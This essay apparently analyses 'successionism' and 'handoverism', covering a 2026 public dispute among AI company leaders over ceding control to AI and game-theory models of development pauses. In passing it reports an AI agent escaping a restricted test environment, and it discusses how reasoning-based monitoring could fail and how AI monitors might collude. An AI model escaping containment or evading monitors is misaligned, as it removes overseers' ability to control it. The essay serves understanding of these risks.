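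This argument is hard to accept in a country where many people aren't Christians. If Christian faith were the only reason for humans to stay in charge, an atheist would have no reason to object to a successor. But Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species without appealing to God, and Émile Torres doesn't appeal to God either when attacking "pro-extinctionists" in Truthdig. A believer and an atheist can oppose succession together without agreeing on why humans matter. The question of who should enforce a ban is more likely to divide them.

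Pope Leo XIV has put human dignity at the centre of the Catholic response. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes of "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human" in the age of AI. Sigal Samuel, who quotes the encyclical in Vox, takes him to mean that people should use technology to relieve problems such as disease but not to augment the species. Transhumanists hope for almost the opposite. Hughes wrote in 2002 that humans "can and should take control of their own biological destiny".

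Samuel finds the Pope's answer insufficient because there has never been a fixed human nature to preserve. Farming changed our jaws, and algorithms are changing our attention. A Catholic could reply that people can remain human through many changes, and that the duty is to protect their dignity. This is a good argument against replacing humans with AI, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular brain implant is a treatment or an augmentation.

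The Pope doesn't fit easily on the American right or left. He has said that he took his name partly from Leo XIII, who defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, because he saw AI as another such revolution. His concern for workers overlaps with that of the unions, and his view of human nature overlaps with that of social conservatives. Fuller had already put Pope Francis's environmentalism on the "down" side, so Catholic teaching is perhaps the best evidence for Fuller's forecast. But religious leaders don't necessarily speak for their congregations. In the Rasmussen poll of young voters, the most religious were the most willing to let AI make government policy, though that result may be unreliable.

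### Links to the authoritarian right

Samuel also claims that successionists are building political power "with links to the authoritarian right". She writes that several rich technologists who have embraced successionism want to escape democratic governments. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos hope for colonies in space, while Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen prefer start-up cities or "network states" that companies would build on Earth. Guillaume Verdon's investors include Balaji Srinivasan, a leading promoter of network states. Samuel adds that these men have won favour with the Trump administration, which has cleared the way for faster AI development.

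The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the men are successionists. Musk, Thiel and Andreessen have all argued for humans surviving or staying in charge, and Samuel gives no evidence that Bezos wants a successor. Garry Tan, another investor she mentions, has denied that e/acc means "replace humans with robots", according to Truthdig. Torres thinks such denials may be marketing and still counts Musk as an extinctionist, but only under a broad definition that also includes Thiel and Altman.

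The philosopher Nick Land is a better example of a link. He is a leading thinker of the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic movement on the right. Fuller, who is himself open to remaking humans, called Land's ideas "very scary" and said Land would let global warming cull our species. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* names Land as a patron saint, along with Verdon's alter ego Beff Jezos. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* also connects up-wing politics to authoritarian ideologies and growing political influence, although many up-wingers want humans to stay in charge.

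The idea of transforming or replacing humanity has just as much history on the left. J. D. Bernal, who imagined mechanised humans leaving the rest behind in a "human zoo", put his hopes in the Soviet Union. Hughes points out that authoritarian socialists also embraced radically transforming human nature. Hughes himself is a social democrat who wants universal health care to cover enhancement and has argued that only a strong liberal democracy could protect posthumans from persecution. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends giving power to digital minds as an extension of liberalism. On the right, the nationalist Bannon wants to ban superintelligence.

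Successionism isn't confined to the authoritarian right, even if some AI investors have friends there. But a permanent handover to AI would be undemocratic whether a libertarian or a socialist arranged it.

### Outside the United States

Hughes's original forecast should be easier to confirm in Europe. The American electoral system makes it hard for third parties to survive, so anyone with unusual views on technology has to join the Democrats or the Republicans. Many European countries elect their parliaments by proportional representation, and Hughes noted that these parliaments already contain parties from every corner of his economic and cultural map. If voters cared enough about succession, a small party could win seats by campaigning on it, but none seems to have done so.

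Opposition to superintelligence crosses national borders. Several British and European parliamentarians signed the October 2025 statement, according to CBS News. So did Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who feared that superintelligence would undermine "the very foundations of our common humanity". Robinson reached this view through human rights and Moore through evangelical Christianity, so the mix of reasons extends beyond the United States. But the signatures of individual politicians don't show how their parties or voters divide.

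Evidence from China is even more limited. Sun spent weeks interviewing people there and concluded that they were less enthusiastic about AI than Americans imagine. She calls their attitude "techno-determinist pragmatism", meaning that they are practical about a technology they expect to arrive whatever they think of it. This is close to the argument from inevitability, except that they don't welcome the outcome. A few weeks of interviews aren't enough to establish how many Chinese people think this way, or whether any of them would accept an AI successor.

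De Garis was more accurate about countries than about parties. He predicted that neither the American nor the Chinese military could risk letting the other get ahead, and that this would make the machines very hard to stop. Trump now gives competition with China as his reason for not slowing AI development. This rivalry could lead to a superintelligence even if hardly anyone in either country wanted one.

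### Would people divide over succession itself?

At the moment, succession divides a small group of technologists and philosophers from almost everyone else. No poll has found anything like the even split among de Garis's lecture audiences. Americans argue instead about how fast to develop AI, whether to worry about China and which level of government should make the rules. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 per cent of voters thought the technology industry should oversee AI, 26 per cent chose state governments and 24 per cent chose Congress.

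Even the violence seems to be about something other than whether AI should succeed humanity. Sun mentions that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house and someone fired shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. These attacks resemble the assassinations and sabotage in *The Artilect War*, but they came without the parties that de Garis expected to form first. Sun blames the attacks on people having no other way to influence companies that are gambling with their futures. Hughes gives a different reason to expect violence in the religion and science journal *Zygon*. He warns that both secular and religious groups have come to believe that humanity's future is at stake, and that people who believe this may think almost anything is justified.

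The public may still care about succession. In the poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 73 per cent of likely voters wanted to protect children from manipulative AI, and 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until someone had proved it safe. The organisers wrote the questions, so both figures may be too high, but human control seems to be about as popular as child protection when pollsters ask about it. The difference is that parents can already see how chatbots affect their children, whereas AI has not yet taken political power from people.

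This could change if people come to believe that AI is conscious. The declaration's supporters agree that AI should never have legal personhood, and that developers should avoid building systems that deserve it. That is easy to support while most people think of AI as a product. But in the 2023 AIMS survey 38 per cent of Americans supported giving legal rights to a sentient AI, and some progressives believe that any being that can suffer should have rights. If those progressives decided that such an AI existed, they might argue with the unions and churches that are now their allies. That would resemble the division over personhood that Hughes described in 2002, and it could split the left as badly as superintelligence has split the right.

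## The 2026 dispute among AI companies over handing control to AI

In the autumn of 2026, executives at the leading AI companies argued publicly about handing society's main decisions to AI. The dispute began with a lecture at Harvard on 22 October by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI. OpenAI then published a version on its website, with a note that the views were Ball's own.

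### How people could lose control without deciding to

In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories, all better than competitors whose human staff use AI. Human managers would only slow such a company down, so its owners would have a strong reason to hand control to the AI. If owners across the economy did this, people would lose control of commerce, and markets might come to serve machines at least as much as people.

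This outcome can occur even if nobody wants it. Suppose two insurers share a market equally, and each has a person approve every large claim, which adds 5 per cent to its prices. If one insurer drops the approvals, it can undercut the other and take most of the customers. The other then has to drop its approvals too. The insurers end up sharing the market equally again, but with no person approving large claims, even if both boards would have preferred to keep someone in the job. A law requiring human approval could have prevented this, but insurance would have cost more.

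Owners might still benefit from companies they no longer run. People with pensions already own shares in firms they know nothing about, and they rely on auditors, courts and regulators to protect their money. Ball's argument is therefore strongest if AI takes over those institutions too, because then no person could tell the owners whether the machines were still working for them. Ball leaves open whether machines that cared about people would make them rich, a few people would keep all the power, or everyone would lose it. He calls the expectation that human primacy will end a "silent consensus" because people in the industry usually whisper it or leave it unsaid.

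Dean Ball wants to prevent the handover of control to AI. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that people built civilisation, so they are entitled to keep directing it. He called this attitude "human chauvinism", a charge Hans Moravec had once made against people who preferred human bodies to machines. Ball proposed limiting the power of AI systems, restricting information about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient's reviewer objected that these measures could give OpenAI and a few other companies a monopoly. The review is hostile, but the objection is reasonable, since most people would have little say in a world run by so few.

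### Altman and Wang reject a handover

OpenAI's Sam Altman was making a similar case by early November. He wrote on X that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence. He also opposed a future in which humans perform whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding, according to The Tribune. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a very similar future economy as one possibility in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman didn't name Amodei, but the resemblance suggests he had him in mind.

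Ruxandra Teslo's essay of 11 November helped spread the word "handoverism". Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, found that few people there welcomed human extinction, but many who wanted humanity to survive thought the best outcome was to entrust its future to a benevolent AI. She cites a recent essay by Scott Alexander as a defence of this view. Alexander would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, the word reached a much larger audience on 16 November, when the investor Bill Gurley posted about it.

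Two days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, appeared together at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. Altman said people in Silicon Valley increasingly claimed that a gradual handover to AI would or should happen. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that he and Brockman both thought it was a terrible idea and differed only over how to prevent it. Altman wanted to guard against both accidental and deliberate handovers, given the pressure from other companies.

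Developers supervise AI models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they solve a problem. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down. If he is right, even a company that sincerely wants to stay in charge of its AI could lose the ability to do so.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the dispute on 22 November, shortly after a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem, with the company's AI, Claude. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He warned that people could lose control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable. He thought a good future probably required the whole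 industry to leave its "default path", but he didn't say what Meta would do differently. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out this omission. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately.

### Axios reports on Anthropic

On the morning of 25 November, Mills (2026) connected these statements to Anthropic in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to unnamed sources in the Axios article, many people at Anthropic think that superintelligent AI should make some of the decisions people make now. Advocates of this view use examples such as self-driving cars. They think it is irrational, and perhaps unethical, to keep a person in charge once statistics show that a machine saves more lives than a person would.

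Mills also quotes remarks Amodei made over several years. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, Amodei said that where lives or safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a television interview the same month, he said that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead scientific research and give orders to humans. The passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the greatest transfer of control, because a system that decides what to reward people for would have great power over how they live.

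These quotations show different attitudes. The remark about safety expresses a wish, the one about research is a prediction, and the one about weapons is conditional on what an enemy does. Mills also reports that Amodei had said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

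### Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks

The same day, Amodei replied on X that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, nobody should sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought the same argument applied "word for word" to AI. NDTV Profit reproduces the post in full.

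This is a stronger position than doubting whether AI would govern well. Someone who objects only that AI might make mistakes should change his mind once it stops making them, but by Amodei's argument, people would be entitled to govern themselves even if an AI could do it better. He and Alexander therefore disagree about what should happen after alignment succeeds.

Amodei then distinguished governing the world from performing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view of automating such tasks "mixed". Automation could save many lives, but in some cases it might put people out of work too quickly, and people might prefer to keep some activities for themselves. He was also cautious about letting AI do alignment research, since people may not be able to trust the results. He thought companies might need to limit how independently AI builds the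 next generation of AI, because it could improve faster than people can control.

The distinction works well for a cancer drug, because a regulator can test the drug and refuse to approve it. It works less well for tasks that give the AI power over many people, such as setting interest rates or drafting a national budget. Officials who approved all such work without being able to check it would already have handed control to the AI. Ball's essay describes how competition could produce this situation one task at a time, so Amodei could be sincere about democracy and still help bring about what Ball fears.

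AI research is the hardest case for Anthropic. Amodei wrote that Claude could not be expected to build one frontier model after another safely with nobody meaningfully supervising or understanding the work. According to the company's stock market filing, cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September. People can supervise code they didn't write, so this doesn't contradict Amodei, but it makes how much they check important. Amodei didn't say where supervision would stop being meaningful.

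Amodei addressed one of his earlier remarks, the one about weapons, although the same article claims he addressed none. He wrote that he had risked Anthropic's future by refusing to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons. But he didn't explain the passage about AI deciding what to reward. He cited *Machines of Loving Grace* only for its section on using AI to help citizens deliberate, which he took to imply that people should keep making the political decisions.

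### Do the slogans change anything?

Amodei also accused unnamed AI chiefs of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" and "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with him against the slogans. Wang's post fits the accusation, since it promised no change at Meta. Similarly, OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher is hard to reconcile with Altman's warnings.

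But Amodei's evidence was that every company, including Anthropic, keeps releasing models that can automate more work. If similar products show that Altman's talk of human control is empty, they equally undermine Amodei's assurances about democracy.

Five days later, on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal. They called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to pass each threshold only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports their view that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond human understanding. Alexander, by contrast, would let an AI rule once people were convinced that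 it was aligned.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is easy to measure but doesn't show whether people can overrule a model, so OpenAI would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

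Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty. OpenAI claims it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. That is a real change in behaviour, but a company could do the same after a security failure without having any view on who should govern the world. A better test of its commitment would be whether it gave up a profitable model that was safe to sell but too capable for people to supervise.

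### The slide and the unnamed sources

Axios's evidence included an old Anthropic slide that emerged during litigation. Mills quotes it as describing the company's "vision for a better world" as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, gives a fuller wording and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. That version is a question about what "our vision for a better world (utopia ruled by god in a box)" is in 5, 10 or 15 years, with "(=infinity!?)" after the last number.

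The fuller version reads like a prompt for discussion, perhaps partly a joke, while Mills's shorter quotation makes it sound more like a settled policy. It is also unclear whether a god in a box would really rule, since somebody presumably controls the box. The slide is good evidence that the founders knew of the idea of benevolent rule by AI, but weak evidence that they had adopted it, and even weaker evidence of what Amodei believed years later.

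Citing unnamed sources, Mills writes that "a consensus has developed among some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to AI. This could describe ten employees or a thousand, since any people who agree form a consensus among themselves. Mills doesn't give the number of sources or say how many of them work at Anthropic. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of a longer Axios story, repeats that the belief is common inside the company, but that claim may come from the same sources. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

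Other people have heard similar views, so it is likely that some Anthropic employees do hold them. Ball told Axios that the silent consensus was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though people don't always think it is good. His remark covers both people who expect a handover and people who want one. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but a newcomer's impression after three weeks can't justify such a precise range. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) repeats the figure.

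Williams thinks one can reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders are much more explicit. Their statements could show what the company is likely to do, but Amodei can disagree with them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing he found to an endorsement of handover was a 2023 slide, possibly the same one, and he doubted it had gone through full corporate approval.

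*Obsolete* makes a different objection, which holds even if Amodei is sincere. It argues that if AI must be democratically accountable, people should first get to decide whether anyone builds it, and that nobody asked them. In a September television interview, Amodei favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments but called it "the work of years". He had also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. On that timetable, companies would make the most important decisions before any such oversight existed. The objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta.

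### Is every company's plan a handover?

Mowshowitz argued on 4 December that the companies have no real alternative to a handover. He thinks their leaders know it is unpopular and not a good solution, but have nothing better, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope people and wiser AIs will work something out. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad in other ways, which is not to build superintelligence. He doesn't count every use of AI as a handover, and jokes that his coding assistant already makes some decisions for him.

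A finance minister who often overrules a superintelligent adviser will usually make her country poorer, but if she never overrules it, the adviser is running the economy. She could try to overrule only its mistakes, but she would need to be about as clever as the adviser to find them.

Amodei would presumably answer that she should sometimes accept a worse result to remain in charge. She could also decide whether pensioners or schools deserve the money, which doesn't depend on who is cleverer. These are good reasons for her to keep her job, but they don't remove the pressure that Ball describes. If a neighbouring country lets its adviser decide everything and grows much faster, voters may demand that she do the same.

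According to Mowshowitz, two researchers at the companies reject a handover. Jan Leike of Anthropic disavowed the silent consensus, which counts against the idea that everyone working on safety at Anthropic wants AI to rule, but he didn't offer a plan for avoiding a handover. Boaz Barak of OpenAI gives a fuller answer, in which people would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and aligned AIs would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Barak thinks this would fail on the present path and that people would quickly lose control. It would also need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

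Whether Barak's plan avoids a handover depends on who can judge the monitors. A patient can keep control over a surgeon who knows far more than she does, because other surgeons can examine the work and testify in court. If only AIs can examine an AI's work, people have to trust that the examiners are honest and aren't cooperating with the system they examine. Using several AIs built in different ways would help, but people would still rely on machines they couldn't check.

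Mowshowitz's argument is therefore convincing for superintelligence without any limit. It is less convincing for AI that is smarter than people but that they can still supervise. Barak's cap and OpenAI's thresholds are meant to preserve that ability to supervise. Mowshowitz would probably call this unstable, since each company would gain by going slightly past the limit, and neither Barak nor OpenAI has explained how to stop that. But he has shown only that nobody has yet produced a good plan, and he says he would welcome one.

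Outsiders could at least find out how far a handover has gone. Mowshowitz cites a proposal by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, for governments to require AI companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would show whether a company that promises human control is quietly removing people from its research. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon gave a reason to expect companies to do so. He wrote that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that committing to AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, so organisations commit more and more to it.

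### Who had something to gain

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They fell below their first-day price on the day Amodei denied wanting a handover, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. A newly listed company has an obvious reason to deny that it wants to take decisions away from its customers.

Anthropic's competitors had reasons to encourage the suspicion. *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two companies had already taken opposite sides in May over whether AI would destroy office jobs. Many people in the industry also thought Anthropic was closest to superintelligence, so a shared limit might slow it down first. Altman discussed the question in commercial terms, saying it was "a terrible sales pitch" to offer a cure for cancer in exchange for all control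 over the future.

All the companies also feared public hostility to AI. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reported that several AI chiefs privately worried about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible Democratic candidate for president, expressed some of that hostility in November, when he said that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

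The table compares what each company said with what it had given up by its own account.

| Company | Position on handover | Costly action it points to | Reason to say it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI must answer to democratic government | Refused the use of its existing models in autonomous weapons | Reassures investors and the public |
| OpenAI | Would sooner never build superintelligence than lose control of it | Paused work on its most capable models in September | Sets it apart from Anthropic |
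| Meta | Society should not accept a handover | None in Wang's post | Lets it criticise a competitor's path without changing its own |

A commercial motive doesn't make a statement false, and competition explains the timing and the insults better than it explains the positions. Amodei had called for democratic control of AI long before the share sale. On 14 September, two months before the quarrel, Altman declared OpenAI to be "on Team Humanity", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, although he had been more relaxed about humans and machines merging in his 2017 essay. The critics have interests of their own. Ball works for Anthropic's main competitor, and *Obsolete* was promoting a book of the same name.

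### A quarrel about power, with nobody defending extinction

No one named in the November dispute publicly defended human extinction. Altman, Amodei and Wang all said that people should remain in control, and Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman's position closely resembled Amodei's. Elon Musk repeated his old prediction that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors", implying that they would lose their independence but still be cared for.

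*Obsolete* traces this picture of the future to Iain Banks's Culture novels, which Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have cited as a guiding vision. In the novels, godlike AIs called Minds make the major decisions while humans enjoy long, free and comfortable lives. The books show why someone horrified by the idea of human extinction might accept a handover, or even look forward to it. Citing them isn't an endorsement of handover, though, because a reader can admire the comfort without wanting the Minds in charge.

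The executives in 2026 were arguing about who could be trusted to keep people in charge, whereas Larry Page and Musk had argued about whether it would matter if digital life replaced people. A successionist could accept either handing control to AI or replacing humans with it, but most arguments for replacement don't apply to a handover. Derek Shiller's case depends on AIs being happier than humans, but an AI that felt nothing could still run a hospital better than a minister. The advocates Mills describes want AI to make decisions because they think it would serve humans better, so they could believe that humans matter more than any machine.

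## What theory predicts about a pause when some developers accept succession

Every executive in the 2026 dispute wanted people to stay in control, yet their companies kept competing to build more capable AI. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why developers who fear losing control might race anyway. It can also show how much harder a pause becomes if one developer doesn't fear losing control.

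### Two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If both pause, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −2. If both race, each gets 4. But if anyone races, there is a 30 per cent chance (q = 0.3) that humans lose control of the AI, and then each developer gets −D instead, where D measures how bad that developer thinks losing control would be. A developer that dreads it might have D = 100, while one that doesn't mind whether humans or AI end up in charge has D = 0.

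Racing alone therefore has an average payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × D, or 7 − 0.3D. The table gives the average payoff for each combination.

| This developer | The other | Average payoff | If D = 100 | If D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Pauses | 7 − 0.3D | −23 | 7 |
| Pauses | Races | −1.4 − 0.3D | −31.4 | −1.4 |
| Races | Races | 2.8 − 0.3D | −27.2 | 2.8 |

With D = 100, each developer does best by doing what the other does. If the other pauses, pausing yields 3 and racing yields −23, and if the other races, racing yields −27.2 and pausing yields −31.4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if either doubts the other. Two such developers could keep up a pause without being forced to if they trusted each other.

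With D = 0, a developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Two indifferent developers would both race and get 2.8 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

The game changes type when racing alone is worth the same as a mutual pause, which happens when 7 − 0.3D = 3, or D is about 13.3. A developer can fall below this threshold without being a successionist. For example, a developer with D = 10 would consider losing control as bad as winning alone is good, and would still race.

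Above the threshold, the confidence a developer needs that the other will pause falls quickly as D rises. At D = 100, pausing rather than racing leaves a developer 26 better off if the other pauses and 4.2 worse off if the other races, so it should pause if it sees at least a 14 per cent chance that the other will. At D = 20, it would gain only 2 and still risk losing 4.2, so that chance must be at least 68 per cent.

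If a developer with D = 100 knows that its rival has D = 0, it expects the rival to race and so races too. One indifferent developer is then enough to prevent a pause. This result assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of losing control from 30 per cent to more than about 34 per cent, the worried developer would do better to stay out. Staying out would reduce the risk but leave the indifferent developer in the lead.

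Some successionists have a D other than 0. Someone who would welcome any AI successor has a negative D, because they see losing control as a gain. Someone who wants only a worthy successor might value one at 50 and a worthless one at −100. They would still accept a mutual pause if they thought an uncontrolled AI had less than about a 58 per cent chance of being worthy.

### Indifferent or optimistic?

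A developer with D = 100, which would be horrified to lose control, will also race if it thinks the danger is small enough. Racing alone is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q, which equals 3 when q is about 6.4 per cent. Below that, it behaves exactly like a developer that wouldn't mind losing control. A third developer might believe q is 30 per cent but race because it expects its rival to. An observer can't tell from conduct alone which of these reasons a developer has for racing.

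A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), derives a similar threshold but gives a mutual pause a value of zero. If losing control is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a pause can hold once the risk reaches 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. The post notes that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, which is also true of the game above. But a worse defeat would increase the trust needed. If pausing while the other raced had a value of −20 instead of −2, the developer with D = 100 would need to be 39 per cent confident that its rival would pause, instead of 14 per cent.

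One reader of the post objected that the people making these decisions have personal stakes. An ageing chief executive might hope that superintelligence would let him live almost forever, which would make winning worth far more to him than to his country. Officials can also accept high risks without being indifferent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

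New evidence would help distinguish optimists from indifferent developers. If an accident convinced everyone that q was 30 per cent, an optimist would become willing to join a pause, but an indifferent developer would not. Spending on safety also helps tell them apart. When both are racing, cutting q from 30 to 20 per cent is worth 10.4 to a developer with D = 100 and only 0.4 to one with D = 0. But a company may also pay for safety to please customers or regulators, so a large budget is weaker evidence of dread than these figures suggest.

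### Penalties

A government doesn't need to know what a developer believes if it can impose a large enough penalty for racing. Suppose a developer pays the penalty as soon as it starts to race. For an indifferent developer (D = 0), racing alone is worth 7 before the penalty and a mutual pause is worth 3, so any penalty above 4 makes even this developer match a pause. Above 4.2, it would pause whatever its rival did, and trust would no longer matter. If inspectors caught only half of those who raced, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

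A developer that welcomed succession would be harder to deter. With D = −50, racing alone is worth 22, so the penalty would have to exceed 19. A fine might not be enough, so a government might have to take away the developer's computers.

This solution works better for companies than for countries, because a state can punish a company within its borders, but there is no world government to fine the United States or China.

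### More than two

If six developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a pause, the chance that all six comply is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. With twenty equally reliable developers, it is about 36 per cent, so the pause will probably fail.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a closely related problem. Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and it takes only one of them to do it. They all want what is best for everyone, but each estimates the action's value with some error, so the decision depends on whoever is most optimistic. In the paper's example, the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts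 is about 50 per cent with four people and, by the same calculation, 97 per cent with twenty.

One of their real examples is a decision the physicist Joseph Rotblat made in 1939. He realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

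Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement recommends. Someone who is alone in thinking an action wise should take the others' restraint as evidence that it isn't. A successionist who believes an AI successor would be best for everyone has reason to follow this advice. The advice has less force for a successionist who disagrees with the others about values, since sharing all the evidence might not reduce that disagreement.

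By the same arithmetic, a pause may never start. If a treaty needed all twenty governments to ratify it and each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, it would come into force only 36 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides the outcome. A pause that needed ratification only by the few countries able to build frontier AI would avoid much of this difficulty.

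Assuming that developers defect independently may understate the danger, because fear of one defector can make others race. Suppose a developer with D = 20 gets the same payoffs as before if anyone else races. It will pause only if it is at least 68 per cent confident that nobody else will race. With five other developers, each 95 per cent likely to keep to the pause, its confidence is 77 per cent and it pauses, but with nineteen others its confidence falls to 38 per cent and it races. That increases the risk for the rest, so developers with a larger D may race too.

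Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove that this kind of spiral can make an arms race certain even when nearly every government would prefer that nobody armed. A tiny share of governments that always arm can cause this if the others are uncertain enough about each other's preferences. So successionists could matter even if they are as rare among developers as the surveys suggest they might be.

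Baliga and Sjöström also find that talking can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero if aggressive governments are rare enough. But a conciliatory message doesn't show that a government is peaceful. In their simplest example, the most peaceful and the most aggressive governments both send one, since both want the other side to disarm. Only the governments in between send a tough message, because they most want to know what the other side will do. If AI companies behave similarly, a sincere company and one that would never pause would both promise to keep humans in charge.

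### What published models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. In one version, skill and risk-taking matter equally to winning, nobody knows how skilled any team is, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If the teams are half as hostile to each other, it falls to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

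This model assumes that every team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1, but successionists might give a disaster some value. If there were two teams and both thought a disaster half as good as success, the risk calculated from the same equations would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. Indifference to losing control would then be dangerous even if the same teams raced, because they would be more careless.

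Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if everyone knows how capable both teams are, because a leader with a close rival has a reason to cut corners. A pause that depends on inspections could therefore add to the danger if it collapsed, since the inspectors might already have shown each side how close the other was.

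In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a simple test for whether two countries can cooperate. Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of coming first. Accelerating when the rival holds back raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared cost of accelerating is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, a joint slowdown can hold, but only if each country can check what the other is doing.

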